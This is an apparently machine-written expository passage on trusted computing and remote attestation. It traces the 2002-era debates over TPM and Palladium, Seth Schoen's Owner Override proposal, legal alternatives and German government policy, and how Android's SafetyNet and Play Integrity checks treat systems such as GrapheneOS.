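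Anderson expected the practice to spread gradually. The police would first use it against a picture of child abuse, litigants would then use it in libel and copyright cases, and eventually a dictator would use it to erase everything a dissident had ever written. Stallman imagined an employee who receives an order to shred audit documents and forwards it to a reporter, whose computer cannot open it.

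AARG!Anonymous answered that the TCPA specification contained no secure clock, no time servers and no lists. Green had already acknowledged that the specification did not require a secure clock, so he expected time servers. Safford noted that any programmer can write software that follows a revocation list, even without special hardware.

Sealing would make such a list harder to evade. On an ordinary PC, an owner can edit the program so that it skips the check, but an edited program cannot open sealed files. Unsealed files would not be affected. Neither the TPM nor Palladium would have searched the disk for unprotected copies of banned documents, although Anderson wrote that all compliant PCs would "delete, or perhaps report" such documents. Stallman's example of the reporter is more plausible, because it requires only that a company seal its email to its own PCs.

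### Free software and the power to certify

Stallman feared that owners might be unable to install free operating systems, because some versions of treacherous computing would require a particular company's authorization. Anderson thought such systems would run but lose much of their usefulness. The GPL, the license on most Linux software, lets anyone modify the code and distribute the result. IBM and Hewlett-Packard were reportedly preparing a trusted version of Linux, which Anderson expected them to submit to an expensive laboratory evaluation to get it certified. A volunteer could still change one line of the code, but the changed version would have no certificate, and protected services would reject it.

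Safford called this "pure invention" because TCPA did not certify code. He and his colleagues already had the chip working under Linux and were preparing to release their software under the GPL. He was again right about the facts of 2002. But anyone who compares a device's measurements with a list of accepted ones is in practice certifying code, regardless of what the chip's specification contains.

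Anderson later objected to the lack of a central certifier. He argued that the maker of a trusted Linux could have sued a single authority that refused to approve it. Without such an authority, the maker would have to persuade many film and music companies in several countries, and most of them would bother only with the most popular systems.

He similarly adjusted his broadest claim, that trusted computing would concentrate power. In 2002 he wrote that the power would belong to whoever controlled "the Fritz chips", and compared the danger to everyone having to use the same bank. Biddle replied that Palladium was a "massive de-centralization of trust", with no master key for Microsoft to hold. By August 2003 Anderson had replaced "the Fritz chips" with "the TC infrastructure", which included the servers that set each application's rules. That version is harder to refute, because an owner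 who holds every key the design allows may still need a company's server to open a file.

### Senator Hollings's bill

Safford could answer most complaints about control by pointing out that owners could turn the chip off. A bill in the US Senate threatened that answer. Fritz Hollings of South Carolina, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee and gave Anderson's "Fritz chip" its name, introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* in March 2002. It would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without government-approved copy protection. The term covered hardware or software that reproduced, displayed or retrieved copyrighted works in digital form, so it included PCs and many of their programs.

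Manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners would have had up to 12 months to agree on a standard, which the Federal Communications Commission would then have made binding. If they did not agree, the commission would have written one itself, and the ban could have taken effect about three years after the bill became law. Hollings reminded a U.S. Senate hearing of two precedents. In 1962 Congress had required television sets to receive all channels, and in 1998 it had required video recorders to recognize a copy-control signal.

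Green wrote in the abstract of his DEF CON talk, *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance* (2002), that the bill would outlaw PC hardware that did not comply with TCPA's specifications. The bill never mentions TCPA, and a TPM alone would not have satisfied it, because the bill's standard had to carry out copyright owners' instructions and a TPM cannot enforce anything. Stallman cited the bill as an example of proposals that would keep old computers off the internet, but it contained no such rule.

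The critics still had reason to worry. Sealing and attestation would have helped a regulator stop owners from altering a mandatory video player. The bill prohibited anyone from knowingly removing or altering the approved technology, so if the commission had chosen a standard that included the TPM, an owner who unplugged IBM's removable chip would have broken the law. The bill required any software in the standard to use open source code, but the law professor Pamela Samuelson warned in *S. 2048*, a USENIX slide, that open-source players and general-purpose computers would probably become illegal.

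College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* reported that entertainment companies had encouraged the bill. Intel, which had led the creation of TCPA, opposed the bill. Its chairman, Andrew Grove, called it "a bigger threat to America's information technologies industry than the recession" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2002). Intel wanted to sell PCs that could play protected films, but it did not want the government to design those PCs.

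The bill died with that Congress at the end of 2002, and InternetNews reported that the committee's next chairman, John McCain, was said to oppose the idea. In January 2003 the record industry's trade association joined two technology groups in rejecting mandatory copy protection on devices, according to Computerworld New Zealand. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected in *RIAA turns against Hollings bill* (2003) that their agreement still allowed the government to enforce specifications that industry had developed "voluntarily". That December the Congressional Research Service (2003) counted only two laws that supported DRM, and neither was a general mandate for computers.

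### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The law would make the technology compulsory | Green | Did not happen |
| Turning it off could be intolerable by 2008 | Anderson | Did not happen on PCs |
| Publishers would use the PC's security chip for DRM | Stallman, Green | Had not happened by 2015, when publishers used other methods |
| Sealed documents would trap firms in Office | Anderson | Did not happen as described, because Microsoft never shipped the nexus |
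| Owners might be unable to install free systems | Stallman | Came true on many phones and consoles, through locked startup |
| Companies would erase documents remotely | Green, Anderson, Stallman | Came true in part, through companies' own servers |
| Owners without approved software would lose access to services | Anderson | Came true on phones, through attestation |
| The chip would protect owners' keys and files | Safford | Came true |

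The critics were most wrong about the PC. By 2008 Microsoft had cut its plan down to just disk encryption, and most owners had never turned on their TPMs. In a note dated 2015, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a platform for enforcing DRM by attestation and concluded that the chips then available were not dangerous. He wrote that the remaining uses were innocent, such as checking that nobody had secretly changed a computer's software, much as Safford had predicted. BitLocker is one of these uses.

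Many other devices did stop owners from changing their software, but through locked startup, in which the device refuses to start any system without an approved signature. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Secure Boot* gives TiVo video recorders and several game consoles as examples. Locked startup is simpler than attestation because it requires no distant verifier or certified chip keys. When PC makers prepared to adopt signed startup in 2011, Anderson's research group objected in *Trusted Computing 2.0*, a post on its blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that Linux might not run at all. The post noted that Linux would at least have run on an old trusted computing PC, though without access to the keys for Windows Media Player. Safford had made a similar distinction nine years earlier. Ordinary PCs can still run Linux, so the fear proved justified mainly for other kinds of device.

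Remote deletion also happened by simpler means. Stallman (2007) described how the internet provider AOL made an American lawyer's email and address list disappear in 2003. AOL did not need to control the lawyer's computer, because the messages were on AOL's servers. The universal blacklist that Anderson and Green described, which would have made every PC refuse a banned file, never appeared.

The prediction about services came true through attestation itself, though on phones rather than PCs. In 2003 Anderson had warned that owners who turned off trusted computing might lose the keys needed to "run your bank account". Stallman added a note in 2022 saying that Google's Play Integrity service checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, and that some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. He also wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation",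 and that this made the threat he had described in 2002 "terrifyingly real". Earlier TPMs could sign attestations too, but few owners had used them.

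## Owner Override and other proposals to give the owner control

Anderson and Stallman attacked trusted computing as a whole. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought most of it would make PCs safer, but he wanted to change attestation because it always reported the machine's real state, even when doing so would harm the owner. His remedy, Owner Override, would let an owner who is physically present make the computer report software it isn't running.

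### From the first sketch to the 2003 paper

In October 2002, representatives of TCPA and Intel met EFF staff and asked how to redesign trusted computing so that it mainly helped people trust their own computers. Cory Doctorow, a writer who attended for EFF, published Schoen's first answer in the Boing Boing post *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*.

This sketch dealt with sealed storage. If a program had sealed data so that the owner couldn't read it, the owner could override the program's policy. In another version, the owner could move sealed data elsewhere even if the creator of the file or program had forbidden it.

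Either version needs a way to stop malware from giving the command. The TCPA and Palladium designs already included one, called physical presence indication, in which the hardware checks that an instruction came from a physical action at the machine, not from software. Schoen saw no reason the same check couldn't guard an override.

In the EFF paper of October 2003, Schoen applied the override to attestation instead. *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, his column in the December issue of Linux Journal, described the proposal most exactly. The owner, when present, could have the TPM sign an attestation as if its registers held values the owner had chosen.

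The register on the laptop with the changed graphics driver ends at 48, but the bank's list requires 16. Under Owner Override, the owner enters a password that proves ownership, confirms the override at the machine and chooses 16. The TPM signs 16 together with the bank's nonce, the laptop sends the log for the original driver, and the bank accepts the result. Malware that had changed the driver could not confirm an override at the machine, so the TPM would sign 48. A passing attestation would therefore mean either that the laptop was running approved software or that its owner had chosen to hide a change.

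The password keeps control with the owner when someone else uses the machine. An employee with a company laptop could perform the physical action but would not have the company's password, so the company could still check what its staff were running.

A commenter on *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP supporting the proposal, asked why owners needed the industry's help. People already fitted game consoles with chips that defeated the manufacturers' restrictions, and the commenter expected similar chips for PCs within weeks. Another commenter replied that owners shouldn't have to attack their own computers to control them. Hardware attacks also cost far more than software attacks, selling the tools for them might violate the DMCA, and later designs could be harder to break into.

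Schoen reported in his column that the companies had so far resisted the idea. TPMs still sign only their real register values.

### One thousand machines

Suppose 1,000 machines contact a bank and a film seller. Of these, 850 run standard software, 100 run software that their owners have altered, and 50 have malware. All 100 owners who altered their software use the override if they can.

| | Standard (850) | Altered by owner (100) | Infected (50) | Total accepted |
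|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 1,000 |
| Attestation | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | 850 |
| Attestation with Owner Override | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | 950 |

The bank worries about infection, so it loses nothing from the override. It still catches all 50 infected machines, and it keeps 100 customers whom it would have turned away under plain attestation.

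The film seller worries about altered players that save unprotected copies. Under plain attestation, it sends films only to the 850 standard machines. With the override, it accepts 950 machines, of which 100 are unsuitable, and it can't tell which. A single unprotected copy can spread to everyone, so the attestation is almost useless to the seller. Schoen intended this result, because the seller was trying to enforce its policy against the owner.

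The bank's result depends on the altered machines being free of malware. If they are infected at the same rate as the other machines, about one in 20, five of the 100 have malware too. Their owners don't know this, so they still use the override to report the standard state, which hides the malware along with their own changes. A more careful design could store the altered state the owner approved and refuse the override if the real registers no longer matched it. Schoen left such details to a committee of the Trusted Computing Group, and in 2004 he acknowledged that nobody had done the research needed to design the user interface.

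Criminals could also persuade owners to misuse the override, as Doctorow conceded in *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"* (2024), a post on his blog Pluralistic. If 50 owners have infected machines and a scammer persuades ten of them to use it, the bank accepts 960 machines, ten of them infected. That is worse than plain attestation, which would have caught all 50, but much better than no attestation.

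Doctorow compared the problem to bank fraud, in which scammers coach their victims to say whatever makes a clerk approve a transfer. He argued that extra checks eventually stop helping, because scammers face them several times a day and learn to pass them, while an honest customer with an emergency faces them for the first time. He considered scammers a smaller risk than letting a company decide what an owner's computer could do.

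### Games and strangers' computers

Schoen conceded that the override would rule out some new uses. Online games could not use attestation to stop cheating, because a player could alter the game to reveal an opponent's hidden position and then report that the original version was running. Projects such as SETI@home, which sent scientific work to volunteers' PCs, could not use attestation to check that a stranger's machine was running the right program or keeping data confidential. In the example, 100 of the 950 accepted volunteers could send back invented results. Security policies that protect people from their own mistakes would also remain hard to enforce.

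He replied that the PCs of 2003 couldn't do any of this, so the override would take nothing away. That is true of existing uses, but it doesn't show that the new uses were worth giving up.

Games also present a conflict between preventing cheating and letting people modify their software, even when nobody wants to exclude competitors. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, described Netrek, an old multiplayer game with public source code. Its servers used a software check to admit only approved, or "blessed", versions of the player's program. Netrek's developers wanted other people to write compatible programs, but they also wanted to prevent cheating, so someone had to examine each new version, even one with a single changed line, before anyone could play with it.

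Doctorow (2022), in *The battle for Ring Zero*, worried that cheating would turn gamers against owner control. Cheats and anti-cheat software had both moved into the most privileged part of the operating system they could reach, and he expected the contest to move into security hardware next. He thought this would not stop determined cheaters but would teach technically skilled people to accept computers that control their owners.

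### Objections from a supporter of trusted computing

A few days after the EFF paper appeared, a blogger who favored trusted computing answered it in Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003). The blogger praised EFF for rejecting the claims that PCs would run only authorized programs and delete illegal files. But the blogger thought the override made no sense and compared it to improving digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. If EFF disliked attestation, the blogger argued, it should have asked the industry to remove it.

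The comparison with certificates fails for the bank. Only an owner can forge an attestation, so the malware on the 50 infected machines can't, and the bank learns something it couldn't learn without attestation. The comparison is nearly right for the film seller. The blogger also acknowledged that the proposal might have subtle advantages but found it too vague to judge. This complaint was fair, because whether the five machines that are both altered and infected pass depends on details Schoen hadn't supplied.

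The blogger also argued that EFF had blamed the wrong feature for lock-in. A word processor that seals its files prevents rival programs from opening them, even if the computer never sends an attestation. Suppose all 850 standard machines have such a word processor, and one owner switches to a rival. Under the 2003 proposal, the owner can report any register values to outsiders, but the TPM still checks the real state before it unseals a file, so the rival program can't open the old files. Schoen's 2002 sketch would have let the owner open them by overriding the seal.

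Schoen had a better answer for files that come from someone else. A program on the owner's PC can seal a film only after the seller sends it, and attestation lets the seller refuse to send it to any player that wouldn't seal it. With the override, one of the 100 owners can claim to have the approved player, receive the film in a different player and keep it unsealed. The override therefore weakens lock-in by outside suppliers but does little about files that an owner's own program has already sealed.

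The blogger wasn't very worried about lock-in as long as customers knew about it in advance, just as people on vacation accept that they will have to eat at local restaurants. But a vacation ends after a week or two, while a company that seals every document makes leaving more expensive each year.

EFF seemed to assume that, without attestation, owners would get the same services with fewer conditions. The blogger's strongest reply was that some companies wouldn't offer new services at all unless they could protect their material, so the choice was between many services with attestation and few without it. The blogger added that if customers hated the new terms, a competitor could profit by offering better ones.

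In the example, a film seller that can exclude altered players might open and serve 850 owners. With the override, it might not open, and those 850 would go without a service they wanted. The bank, however, already serves all 1,000 customers, and if it adopts plain attestation, 100 people with altered but clean machines lose their accounts. The objection is therefore sound only for services that depend on attestation, not for those that came before it. Film companies later sold films online without using the PC's security chip, which suggests that fewer services depended on it than the blogger expected.

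### Why opting in does not protect the owner

Intel drafted a policy on owner choice and control for LaGrande Technology, its planned hardware for isolating programs from one another. The draft promised that owners could choose whether to opt in. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, replied that the mere existence of attestation could harm people who never used it.

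He borrowed an argument about secret ballots from the economist Thomas Schelling. Nobody can effectively bribe or threaten a voter who can't prove how they voted. If polling stations offered optional receipts, an employer could demand to see one, and a worker who had declined the receipt would look suspicious. Before attestation, computer owners were like voters without receipts. A website couldn't punish them for refusing to prove what software they had, because none of them could prove it.

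In the example, customers who opt in to attestation make those who don't look riskier. Before attestation, the bank knows only that 50 of its 1,000 customers' machines are infected, or one in 20. Once the 850 owners of standard machines opt in, the remaining 150 machines include all 50 infected ones, or one in three. The bank now has a good reason to turn that group away, although nothing about the 100 altered machines has changed. As Schoen put it, people with unusual software could lose services because other people decided to opt in.

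He also criticized Intel for treating control as the power to turn features on and off. Control of a computer normally includes more than working its power switch, such as changing the software, making backups and examining what a program is doing. For attestation, he wanted control to include choosing the register values that the machine reports.

Owners might not understand what they had agreed to, either. Schoen described a program that uses attestation to set up a channel to its publisher, encrypted so that the owner cannot read it. The program could send personal data through the channel and stop working if the owner blocked it. Direct anonymous attestation would not fully protect privacy, because a relying party could insist on a setting that let it link attestations from the same machine. Owners could detect the setting but could avoid it only by giving up the service.

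Intel acknowledged that its policy was not binding. Schoen contrasted it with the license for DTCP, a copy-protection system that Intel had helped develop. That license was a 49-page contract with detailed rules for manufacturers. He argued that if Intel could require other companies to restrict what customers did with films, it could also require them to protect customers' privacy.

The Trusted Computing Group's draft principles went further than Intel's and condemned using "coercion" to make people attest. But the draft allowed coercion where it was "completely appropriate", for example where a company needed it to remain in business, and suggested that a bank that didn't insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen replied in his 2004 comments that banks didn't insist on it at the time and that phishing had caused no widely reported bank failures. He also thought the exception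 would expand, because if one company gained an advantage by demanding attestations, its competitors could say that they now had to do the same.

Attestation could also shut out less common software without anyone intending it. Before accepting a new operating system, a verifier has to find out whether it is safe, which Schoen thought might cost millions of dollars. If the research costs a bank $1 million and 10,000 of its customers use the system, the bank spends $100 per customer. If each brings in $50 a year, the bank needs two years to recover the cost, and it may prefer to lose those customers.

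Without attestation, people who want compatibility can do the work themselves. The developers of Samba, a free file server, studied how Microsoft's servers communicated and wrote a replacement that worked with Windows PCs, without needing Microsoft's help. If Windows had required attestations from servers, Samba's developers could not have made their program work with it until Microsoft, which had the least to gain, agreed to accept the program.

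Schoen expected websites to use attestation to exclude browsers. Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal made that forecast relevant again in 2023, and EFF again defended an owner's right to send a false description of their device in *WEI?*.

### Making attestation harder to demand

In his 2004 comments to the Trusted Computing Group, EFF's Schoen suggested several designs besides Owner Override that would make attestation less useful against owners.

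The simplest proposal was to remove attestation and keep sealed storage, much as the Unlimited Freedom blogger had suggested. An owner would start the PC from a trusted disk, create a secret key and seal it, and each later use of the key would show that the software had not changed. Using the key would prove nothing to a stranger, because only the owner would know which software it was sealed to. A bank could ask its customers to register such keys and would then detect any infection that altered the measured software after registration, but not malware that was already there.

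Another proposal was to give the owner the private attestation key, or to let the owner create one and load it into the TPM. The owner could then sign any report, so verifiers would have to trust the owner as well as the chip. Schoen considered this roughly equivalent to the override and easier to add to the existing design. But malware can steal a key that the owner keeps on the PC, and some of the 50 infected machines could then pass the bank's check. The override is meant to prevent this by requiring the owner to be physically present.

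Members of the Trusted Computing Group raised a harder case, in which a manufacturer sends secret designs to a supplier under a contract that forbids copying. The manufacturer wants assurance that the supplier's PCs will enforce the contract. An override would let the supplier evade the contract, just as it would let a chip's owner evade a regulator. Schoen suggested that organizations should be able to verify each other's machines only if they had specifically arranged it in advance, though he had not worked out a mechanism. The supplier could then let the manufacturer verify its PCs without letting every software company and website do the same.

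Schoen also proposed "slow attestations", which a TPM could produce with little computation but a verifier would need a lot of computing time to check. In a basic version, the TPM would add a random number before signing and keep that number secret, so the verifier would have to search for it. Many computers could share the search, so Schoen preferred a puzzle whose steps a computer has to perform in order.

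If each check takes an hour, a manufacturer that verifies 20 laptops at a supplier needs 20 hours of computing time, but a bank with a million logins a day would need about 42,000 computers running around the clock. Schoen warned that the scheme would fail if relying parties found a quicker substitute for the full check, and sealed storage could provide one. The bank could run the slow check once, give the laptop a key sealed to its approved state, and then have the laptop prove at every login that it can use the key.

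### Legal limits on misuse

Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar who wrote about trusted computing for a Stanford blog, thought that Owner Override would do both too little and too much. He observed in *Owner Override* that a service could still exclude rival programs by giving its own program a secret and sealing it. The override would also prevent every use of attestation that had to work against a dishonest owner, including some he considered legitimate. In some cases, it might be illegal under the DMCA, the European Copyright Directive or criminal law.

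He suggested regulating the relying party instead. Owners' machines would always send true measurements, but a service could use them to refuse a connection only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could reject an insecure messaging program, but not Yahoo's program if it was as safe as AOL's own. In *My own take on the trusted computing debate* (2003), he mentioned a paper he had finished that spring, which set out the idea more fully.

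Bechtold found a precedent in the settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft. The settlement required Microsoft to disclose technical information to competitors but let it withhold some details of its security and DRM technology. The company could use this exception to protect security, but not merely to prevent competition.

Unlike the override, a law of this kind could distinguish changes that keep a machine secure from changes that weaken it. Suppose 60 of the 100 owners who altered their machines installed a rival browser that is as secure as the standard one, and the other 40 turned off an important protection. The override gets all 100 past the bank. Under Bechtold's rule, the bank would have to accept the 60 but could refuse the 40. If it did, it would accept 910 machines in total. Someone would still have to pay for the research to determine which browsers were equally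 secure.

The rule is weak because the film seller could call copy protection a security requirement and refuse all 100 altered machines. The Trusted Computing Group's draft principles contained a similar rule, without legal force, that applications should reject a configuration only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen objected that companies can describe almost anything as a security goal, including keeping a competitor's product out. Bechtold recognized the same danger and noted that the court in the Microsoft case had too. He also doubted that the United States would pass such a law soon.

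Bechtold did not choose between the proposals, but suspected that lawyers would prefer his legal rule and technologists would prefer Schoen's override. The override takes effect without a court or an investigation, but it treats every deliberate change alike. The legal rule can depend on the reason for a refusal, but an excluded owner has to wait for someone to enforce it.

### Who chooses the keys

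By 2012 much of the argument had moved from attestation to signed startup. In *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, a talk at Google and the Long Now Foundation, Doctorow (2012) distinguished two ways to build it. In "lockdown", the manufacturer chooses whose signatures the device trusts, and the device refuses to run software without one. In "certainty", the owner makes that choice, and the device reports whether someone the owner trusts signed the software. The owner then decides whether to run it.

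Doctorow assigned these checks to the TPM. On PCs the firmware performs them, but that doesn't affect his distinction. He gave Apple's iOS as a rough example of lockdown, because it ran only software Apple had approved. He called Android's approach "freedom, but not certainty" because it let owners choose to run anything but could not assure them before startup that they were getting the software they expected.

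Keys chosen by the owner would help all three groups in the example. The 850 owners with standard software could confirm that it was intact, the 100 with altered software could confirm that they were running the version they had chosen, and many of the 50 with malware could discover it. The bank would still accept only 850 machines, because the owner's choice of keys doesn't change the bank's list. But the idea could improve Owner Override. If the machine allowed an override only when its software matched the owner's list, the five altered machines with hidden malware would no longer pass.

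Doctorow was less confident than Schoen that giving control to owners would be enough. The first person to set up a machine, who might be a customs officer, would choose its keys and lock the list. A government could require its own keys on every imported computer. Since the design makes tampering obvious, an informer could see at a glance whether a citizen had replaced the government's keys.

Many people also use computers that belong to someone else. Schoen counted a company's control over its employees' laptops as an advantage of his proposal, because it showed that businesses would lose nothing. Doctorow saw that control as a problem. Employers already installed keys on work devices that let them read encrypted traffic, including an employee's messages to a doctor or a union, and few people objected because the company owned the devices.

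He sketched a user override to deal with this. A customer in an internet café could pause the café's operating system, which the computer would encrypt and store, and start a different one from a memory stick. Afterwards the computer would erase the customer's files and restore the café's system. This would protect the customer from the owner's spying and the owner from any malware the customer brought. Doctorow admitted that he had no general solution for conflicts between owners and users.

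### The German government as an owner

Governments usually enter these disputes as regulators, but they also buy large numbers of computers. Germany's security agency, the BSI, set up a group in August 2002 to examine the TPM and Palladium, and 17 people worked in it by the following spring. In a reply to parliamentary questions, *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2003), the government said it would use Palladium in the federal administration only if it had complete control over all the security mechanisms and interfaces, and that it would have to verify the necessary software itself.

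The government also argued on behalf of other users, warning that far-reaching censorship could become possible if an outside authority's servers determined how people could handle documents. It concluded that manufacturers should design hardware and software to give the user alone full control.

The Interior Ministry returned to the subject in a white paper on trusted computing and secure boot in November 2012. According to a press release from FSFE (2012), which had campaigned for many of the same requirements, the ministry wrote that owners must be able to manage and monitor all trusted computing systems in their devices. Anyone else could take control of them only with the owner's "conscious and informed consent". Manufacturers were to deliver devices with these systems switched off, and owners had to be able to switch them off again later without affecting hardware or software that didn't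 use them.

These demands covered much of what Doctorow meant by certainty, but they did not answer Schoen's objection to opting in. A bank that requires attestation does use trusted computing, so the last guarantee would not help a customer it turned away. None of the passages FSFE quoted would let an owner send a false report.

The government could worry less about this than a household. A bank might accept losing 100 customers with altered machines, but few manufacturers want to lose a national government as a customer, and a government can write its demands into a purchasing contract. Matthias Kirschner, FSFE's German coordinator, urged the government to put its demands in its contracts. The white paper also called on manufacturers to offer private buyers equipment they could fully control. In a letter to a federal minister the following July, Kirschner (2013) wrote that he had seen no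 response from manufacturers.

A month later, the newspaper site Zeit Online reported on internal papers from the economics ministry. Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013) recounts that the papers called trusted computing "in this form" unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure. In a statement that Kirschner quoted on an FSFE mailing list, the BSI responded that it was not warning the public, companies or the administration against Windows 8, but that it saw critical aspects in certain uses.

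One of its concerns was that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage, as Reuters (2013) reported. Microsoft declined to comment on the BSI's statement but told Reuters that PC makers could turn the TPM off, so customers could buy machines with it disabled. This left the choice to manufacturers, whereas the white paper had asked that owners have it.

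## Attestation on Android phones: SafetyNet and Play Integrity

Remote attestation became routine on Android phones through a free service that Google offers to app developers. Google launched the first version, SafetyNet Attestation, in 2017. As MacDonald and Herwig recount in *AttestLens* (2026), it introduced a successor, the Play Integrity API, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025. (An API is an interface through which one program asks another for a service.)

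SafetyNet let a bank ask Google whether a customer's phone was running an unaltered version of Android. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes the exchange. The bank's server sent its app a nonce, and Google's software on the phone ran several checks and reported the results to Google's server. Google's server signed a verdict, which the app passed to the bank's server to verify.

The SafetyNOT study identified 62 apps that called SafetyNet and found that none implemented its checks correctly, according to *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023). If an app checked the verdict on the phone instead of on the server, the phone's owner could change the app to ignore the result.

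### How an app gets a verdict

With Play Integrity, Google is again the verifier and the bank is the relying party. Suppose a customer uses the bank's app to transfer $500. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* and its reference page *Integrity verdicts* describe the attestation process.

1. The app hashes the details of the transfer and gives the hash to Google's software on the phone.
2. That software gathers evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's server.
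3. Google's server returns an encrypted token containing the hash and Google's verdicts.
4. The app sends the token and the transfer to the bank's server, which checks that the hash matches the transfer.
5. The bank approves the transfer, asks for more proof of identity or refuses.

In what Google calls a standard request, the hash no longer matches if a thief changes $500 to $5,000 along the way. The request takes a few hundred milliseconds because the phone reuses some evidence from earlier checks. A "classic" request uses a nonce, gathers fresh evidence and takes a few seconds, so Google recommends it only for occasional, highly valuable actions.

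Besides describing the operating system, the token shows the bank whether the app matches the version on Google Play, Google's app store, and whether the customer's account got it there. Developers can also check whether other apps could record the screen or control the phone, since scammers sometimes use such apps to empty accounts.

Another option, device recall, lets a developer store three yes-or-no values about a phone on Google's servers, where they remain even if the owner resets the phone. Three values allow only eight combinations, too few to identify one phone among millions, but a developer can use them to mark a phone that has been used for abuse. The mark might remain after someone else buys the phone secondhand.

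### What each label requires

Google can give a phone three labels. On Android 13 and later, it applies these rules:

- Basic integrity requires a physical phone whose hardware can produce an attestation that Google's root key vouches for. The owner may have altered the system.
- Device integrity requires a phone model that Google has certified, running the manufacturer's certified version of Android with the bootloader locked. A locked bootloader starts only a system signed with a key it trusts.
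- Strong integrity requires all of that plus security updates from the past year.

Developers receive only the device label unless they ask for the others. Google certifies a phone only if it passes hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and ships with Google's anti-malware software.

These rules date from May 2025, when Google began requiring hardware evidence for every label on Android 13 or later and added the one-year limit to the strong label. Elliott (2024) had announced the change for Google the previous December in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*. He wrote that hardware evidence would make the verdicts much harder to fake and reduce the data Google collected from phones by about 90 percent.

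Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that the new rules would reduce device labels by about 0.4 percent and strong labels by about 14.5 percent. Most of the phones losing the strong label would have been ordinary phones without a recent update, not phones that their owners had altered.

Google also began to withhold the basic and strong labels from apps that the owner had not installed or updated through Google Play. An owner who downloads the same app elsewhere can therefore get a weaker verdict on an identical phone.

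### When the bank checks the phone itself

Android also offers hardware key attestation, which lets the bank act as its own verifier. The bank's server sends a random number, and the app requests a new key from the phone's security hardware. The hardware certifies the key in a signed statement that includes the random number, the app's identity, the age of the system's security updates and a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system.

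A chain of certificates connects this statement to a root key at Google. As Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains, the server has to check that the chain ends at that root and that the phone's secure hardware, not ordinary software, made the statement. It also checks the chain against Google's list of revoked keys. The bank then applies its own rules.

The statement identifies who signed the system, so an ordinary update, unlike the repaired graphics driver in the earlier example, doesn't require a new entry on the bank's list.

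The hardware also reports how the phone started. "Verified" means that the system passed a check against the manufacturer's key. "SelfSigned" means that the bootloader is locked but checks the system against a key the owner installed. A server that accepts only "Verified" excludes every alternative system. If it also accepts "SelfSigned", it can choose which owner-installed keys to trust.

In the following example, one bank requires Google's device label. The other bank uses key attestation, accepts either the phone maker's operating system or GrapheneOS (a security-focused version of Android), and requires an update from the past year.

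| Phone | Google's labels | Bank requiring device label | Bank with its own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's system, updated last month | Basic, device, strong | Accepted | Accepted |
| Maker's system, last updated three years ago | Basic, device | Accepted | Refused |
| GrapheneOS, updated last month | Basic | Refused | Accepted |
| Owner's own version of Android, bootloader locked | Basic | Refused | Refused |
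| Altered system, bootloader unlocked | Basic | Refused | Refused |

The second bank's list helps the GrapheneOS owner, who now has to persuade the bank but not Google. It does nothing for the owner who built a private version of Android, unless the bank adds that owner's key. Neither bank lets owners give a false answer. Google keeps some control over the second bank's checks, because it certifies the hardware keys and publishes the list of revoked ones.

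Checking phones directly through key attestation takes more work. Google presents Play Integrity as a way to get the benefits of key attestation without the complexity, and the 62 apps in SafetyNOT suggest that developers care about avoiding that complexity. Few developers seem to have used key attestation directly. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* cites earlier work that found it in only five of 112,886 apps.

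### A current system that fails Google's check

GrapheneOS runs mainly on Google's Pixel phones. An owner unlocks the bootloader, installs the system and relocks the bootloader with GrapheneOS's key. The phone can then produce a valid hardware attestation, but it cannot get Google's "device" or "strong" label, because GrapheneOS is not a manufacturer's certified system.

The GrapheneOS project asks developers in its *Attestation compatibility guide* to use key attestation and accept its official keys. It publishes a key fingerprint for each supported phone that still receives proper security updates, from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10. For phones whose makers shipped faulty key attestation, it suggests that developers accept either key attestation or Play Integrity.

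According to the guide, extracted attestation keys are still a weakness. A server can reduce this risk by "pinning", which means remembering the key a phone first used and requiring it later. That protects an existing customer but doesn't prove that the first phone was genuine.

An owner's report from early 2026, *Pixel 8 Pro failing the Google Play basic integrity check*, shows how confusing the labels can be. After trouble with the ChatGPT app, the owner ran a program that displays Play Integrity verdicts. Google recognized the program but gave the phone no label. The owner had installed the program from another app store, so under the 2025 rules the phone could not have received even the basic label.

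GrapheneOS argues that its system is more secure than those Google accepts, and that apps exclude it only because the project does not license Google's apps and services. Google's rules partly support this. A phone running the manufacturer's system can keep the device label after three years without an update, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone cannot get it. The device label therefore shows that Google has certified the system and that nobody has altered it, not how secure the phone is compared with others.

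Still, a bank has reasons to want a third party's certification. The bank may know nothing about GrapheneOS, and the project's opinion of its own security is not independent evidence. Schoen had warned in 2004 that evaluating an unfamiliar system could cost a company more than the system's users were worth to it. GrapheneOS offers the bank a way to identify the operating system, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust it.

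### Google's reasons and its 80 percent figure

Google says developers can use Play Integrity against fraud, bots, cheating and data theft. Elliott reported that apps using Play Integrity features had 80 percent less unauthorized use on average than other apps.

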